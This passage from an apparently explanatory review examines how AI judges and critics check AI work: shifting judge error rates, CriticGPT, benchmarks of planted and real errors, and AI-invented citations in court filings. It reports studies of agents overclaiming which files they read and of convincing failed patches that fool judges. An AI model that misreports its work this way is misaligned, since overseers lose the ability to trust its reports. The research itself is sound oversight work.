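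On the same issues, judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations built on a different agent framework. The data are observational, but they support the view that a judge's reliability depends on the capability gap between judge and model as well as on the judge's own quality.

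A judge's error rates can change when the agent changes, which makes it hard to measure them once and then correct for them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches and 40% of bad ones from an old agent that solves 60% of issues. It will accept 70% of that agent's patches. A new agent also solves 60%, but its failures are more convincing, and the judge accepts 50% of them. The judge now accepts 74% of patches, an apparent improvement of four points. Correcting with the old error rates gives (0.74 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 68%, so the apparent improvement doubles to eight points. In Li's data, such corrections raised the average error in comparing two versions of an agent from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of each new version's work against real outcomes.

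For some claims, software can record what really happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for agents that must review a collection of files. A program records which files' contents reached the agent. A judge compares this record with the agent's report and counts an overclaim if the agent says it read files in full but never accessed at least one of them and doesn't disclose this. The judge sees neither the agent's transcript nor its workspace, so the agent has little chance to explain away an unread file.

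### Critics that help a reviewer

Another approach gives the reviewer an assistant that looks for faults. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what CriticGPT should find. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The researchers also built a search procedure that let them choose between fuller critiques and shorter ones with fewer false bugs.

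Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off. When o3 only had to label papers, it caught 16 percentage points more of the fabricated ones than when it also wrote a review, but it falsely flagged 39 points more of the real ones. Which setting is better depends on what the reviewer does with the reports. If checking a reported fault takes ten minutes and missing a real one wastes ten hours, a report is worth checking if its chance of being right is above 1 in 60. But a reviewer who believes every report without checking will mark down sound work for faults it doesn't have.

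Recent AI critics find many planted errors and far fewer natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a model to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 published AI papers, some in the main claims and others in minor details. They tested a review system that reads each paper three times, first for an outline, then for the details, and finally to write the review. Given four attempts, it found over 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this advantage came from the underlying model, since an older system also improved considerably when the researchers switched it to the same version of Claude.

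A second test used papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. The system identified the exact error in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. The planted contradictions may have been easier to spot, because human raters found that 34% of a sample did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, while the systems had been designed for machine learning. Neither test counted faults that the system invented, although authors who tried it disagreed most with the weaknesses it listed.

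It is easier to tell that a solution contains an error than to identify the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents sets of long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, in most of the sets, marked the specific error in the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore measure whether a critic persuades a judge by pointing to the real flaw or by making a false objection that happens to lead to the right verdict.

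The table shows the best model's results on four of the sets. The F1 score measures how well the model separated correct material from flawed material, where 1 is perfect.

| Material | F1 score | Real error identified, best model | Real error identified, human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science solutions | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
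| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | – | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to critics. It covers cases like the random-walk program in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, which the judge was right to reject but rejected because of a false calculation. An ordinary accuracy test counts such a verdict as a success. But a critic that can win without finding the real fault may also be able to win against a correct answer.

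Some of the difficulty comes from the arguments themselves, since the experts also disagreed about exactly what was wrong with them. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some noise. The errors were either ordinary model mistakes or introduced by people and models asked to write flawed solutions, so Recchia and colleagues caution that deceptive models might make different ones.

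### Invented citations in court filings

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts over 1,000 court filings with citations invented by AI, and the number is growing each year. Most seem to come from lawyers or unrepresented litigants who trusted a chatbot and did not check its output. The filings therefore show how exposed reviewers are to false evidence, but not how well they would cope with a model that was trying to deceive them.

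Newer models still produce false legal citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up the cases cited in the drafts. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. One false citation gave a real volume and page number, but the case printed there had a different name. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

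To test automatic detectors, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short passages, mostly from real briefs written before 2022, and planted errors in half of those. Agents that could search the web and a free database of court opinions performed best. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct.

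False alarms would be more of a burden in practice, because errors would be rarer than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. Suppose 66 of the 1,000 citations in a set of filings are false, which matches GPT-5.1's rate. If the detectors flag correct and false citations as often as they did in the test, GPT-5 would flag about 56 of the false ones and 370 correct ones. Claude would flag about 41 false ones and 60 correct ones.

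Detection rates vary with the kind of error. Most of the agents found over 80% of the cases that did not exist or had the wrong name. GPT-5 also caught 95% of quotations with a word or two replaced by synonyms, and 83% of false descriptions of what a court had decided. It caught only 53% of wrong page numbers, largely because many free copies of court opinions omit the official page numbers.

As in Naboulsi's study, gaps in the database can make real citations look false. The test included 132 correct citations that the free database did not contain. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the others through further searches. GPT-5's thorough checking took about 15 steps per passage, or between four and five per citation. At that rate, checking the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected, which has over 1,000 citations, would take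 more than 4,000 steps.

A commercial legal database would help, but the people who most need to check citations often can't afford one. Unrepresented litigants also account for a growing share of false citations. In Canada, a free public database covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, and one tribunal has said that confirming whether a case exists takes only a simple search.
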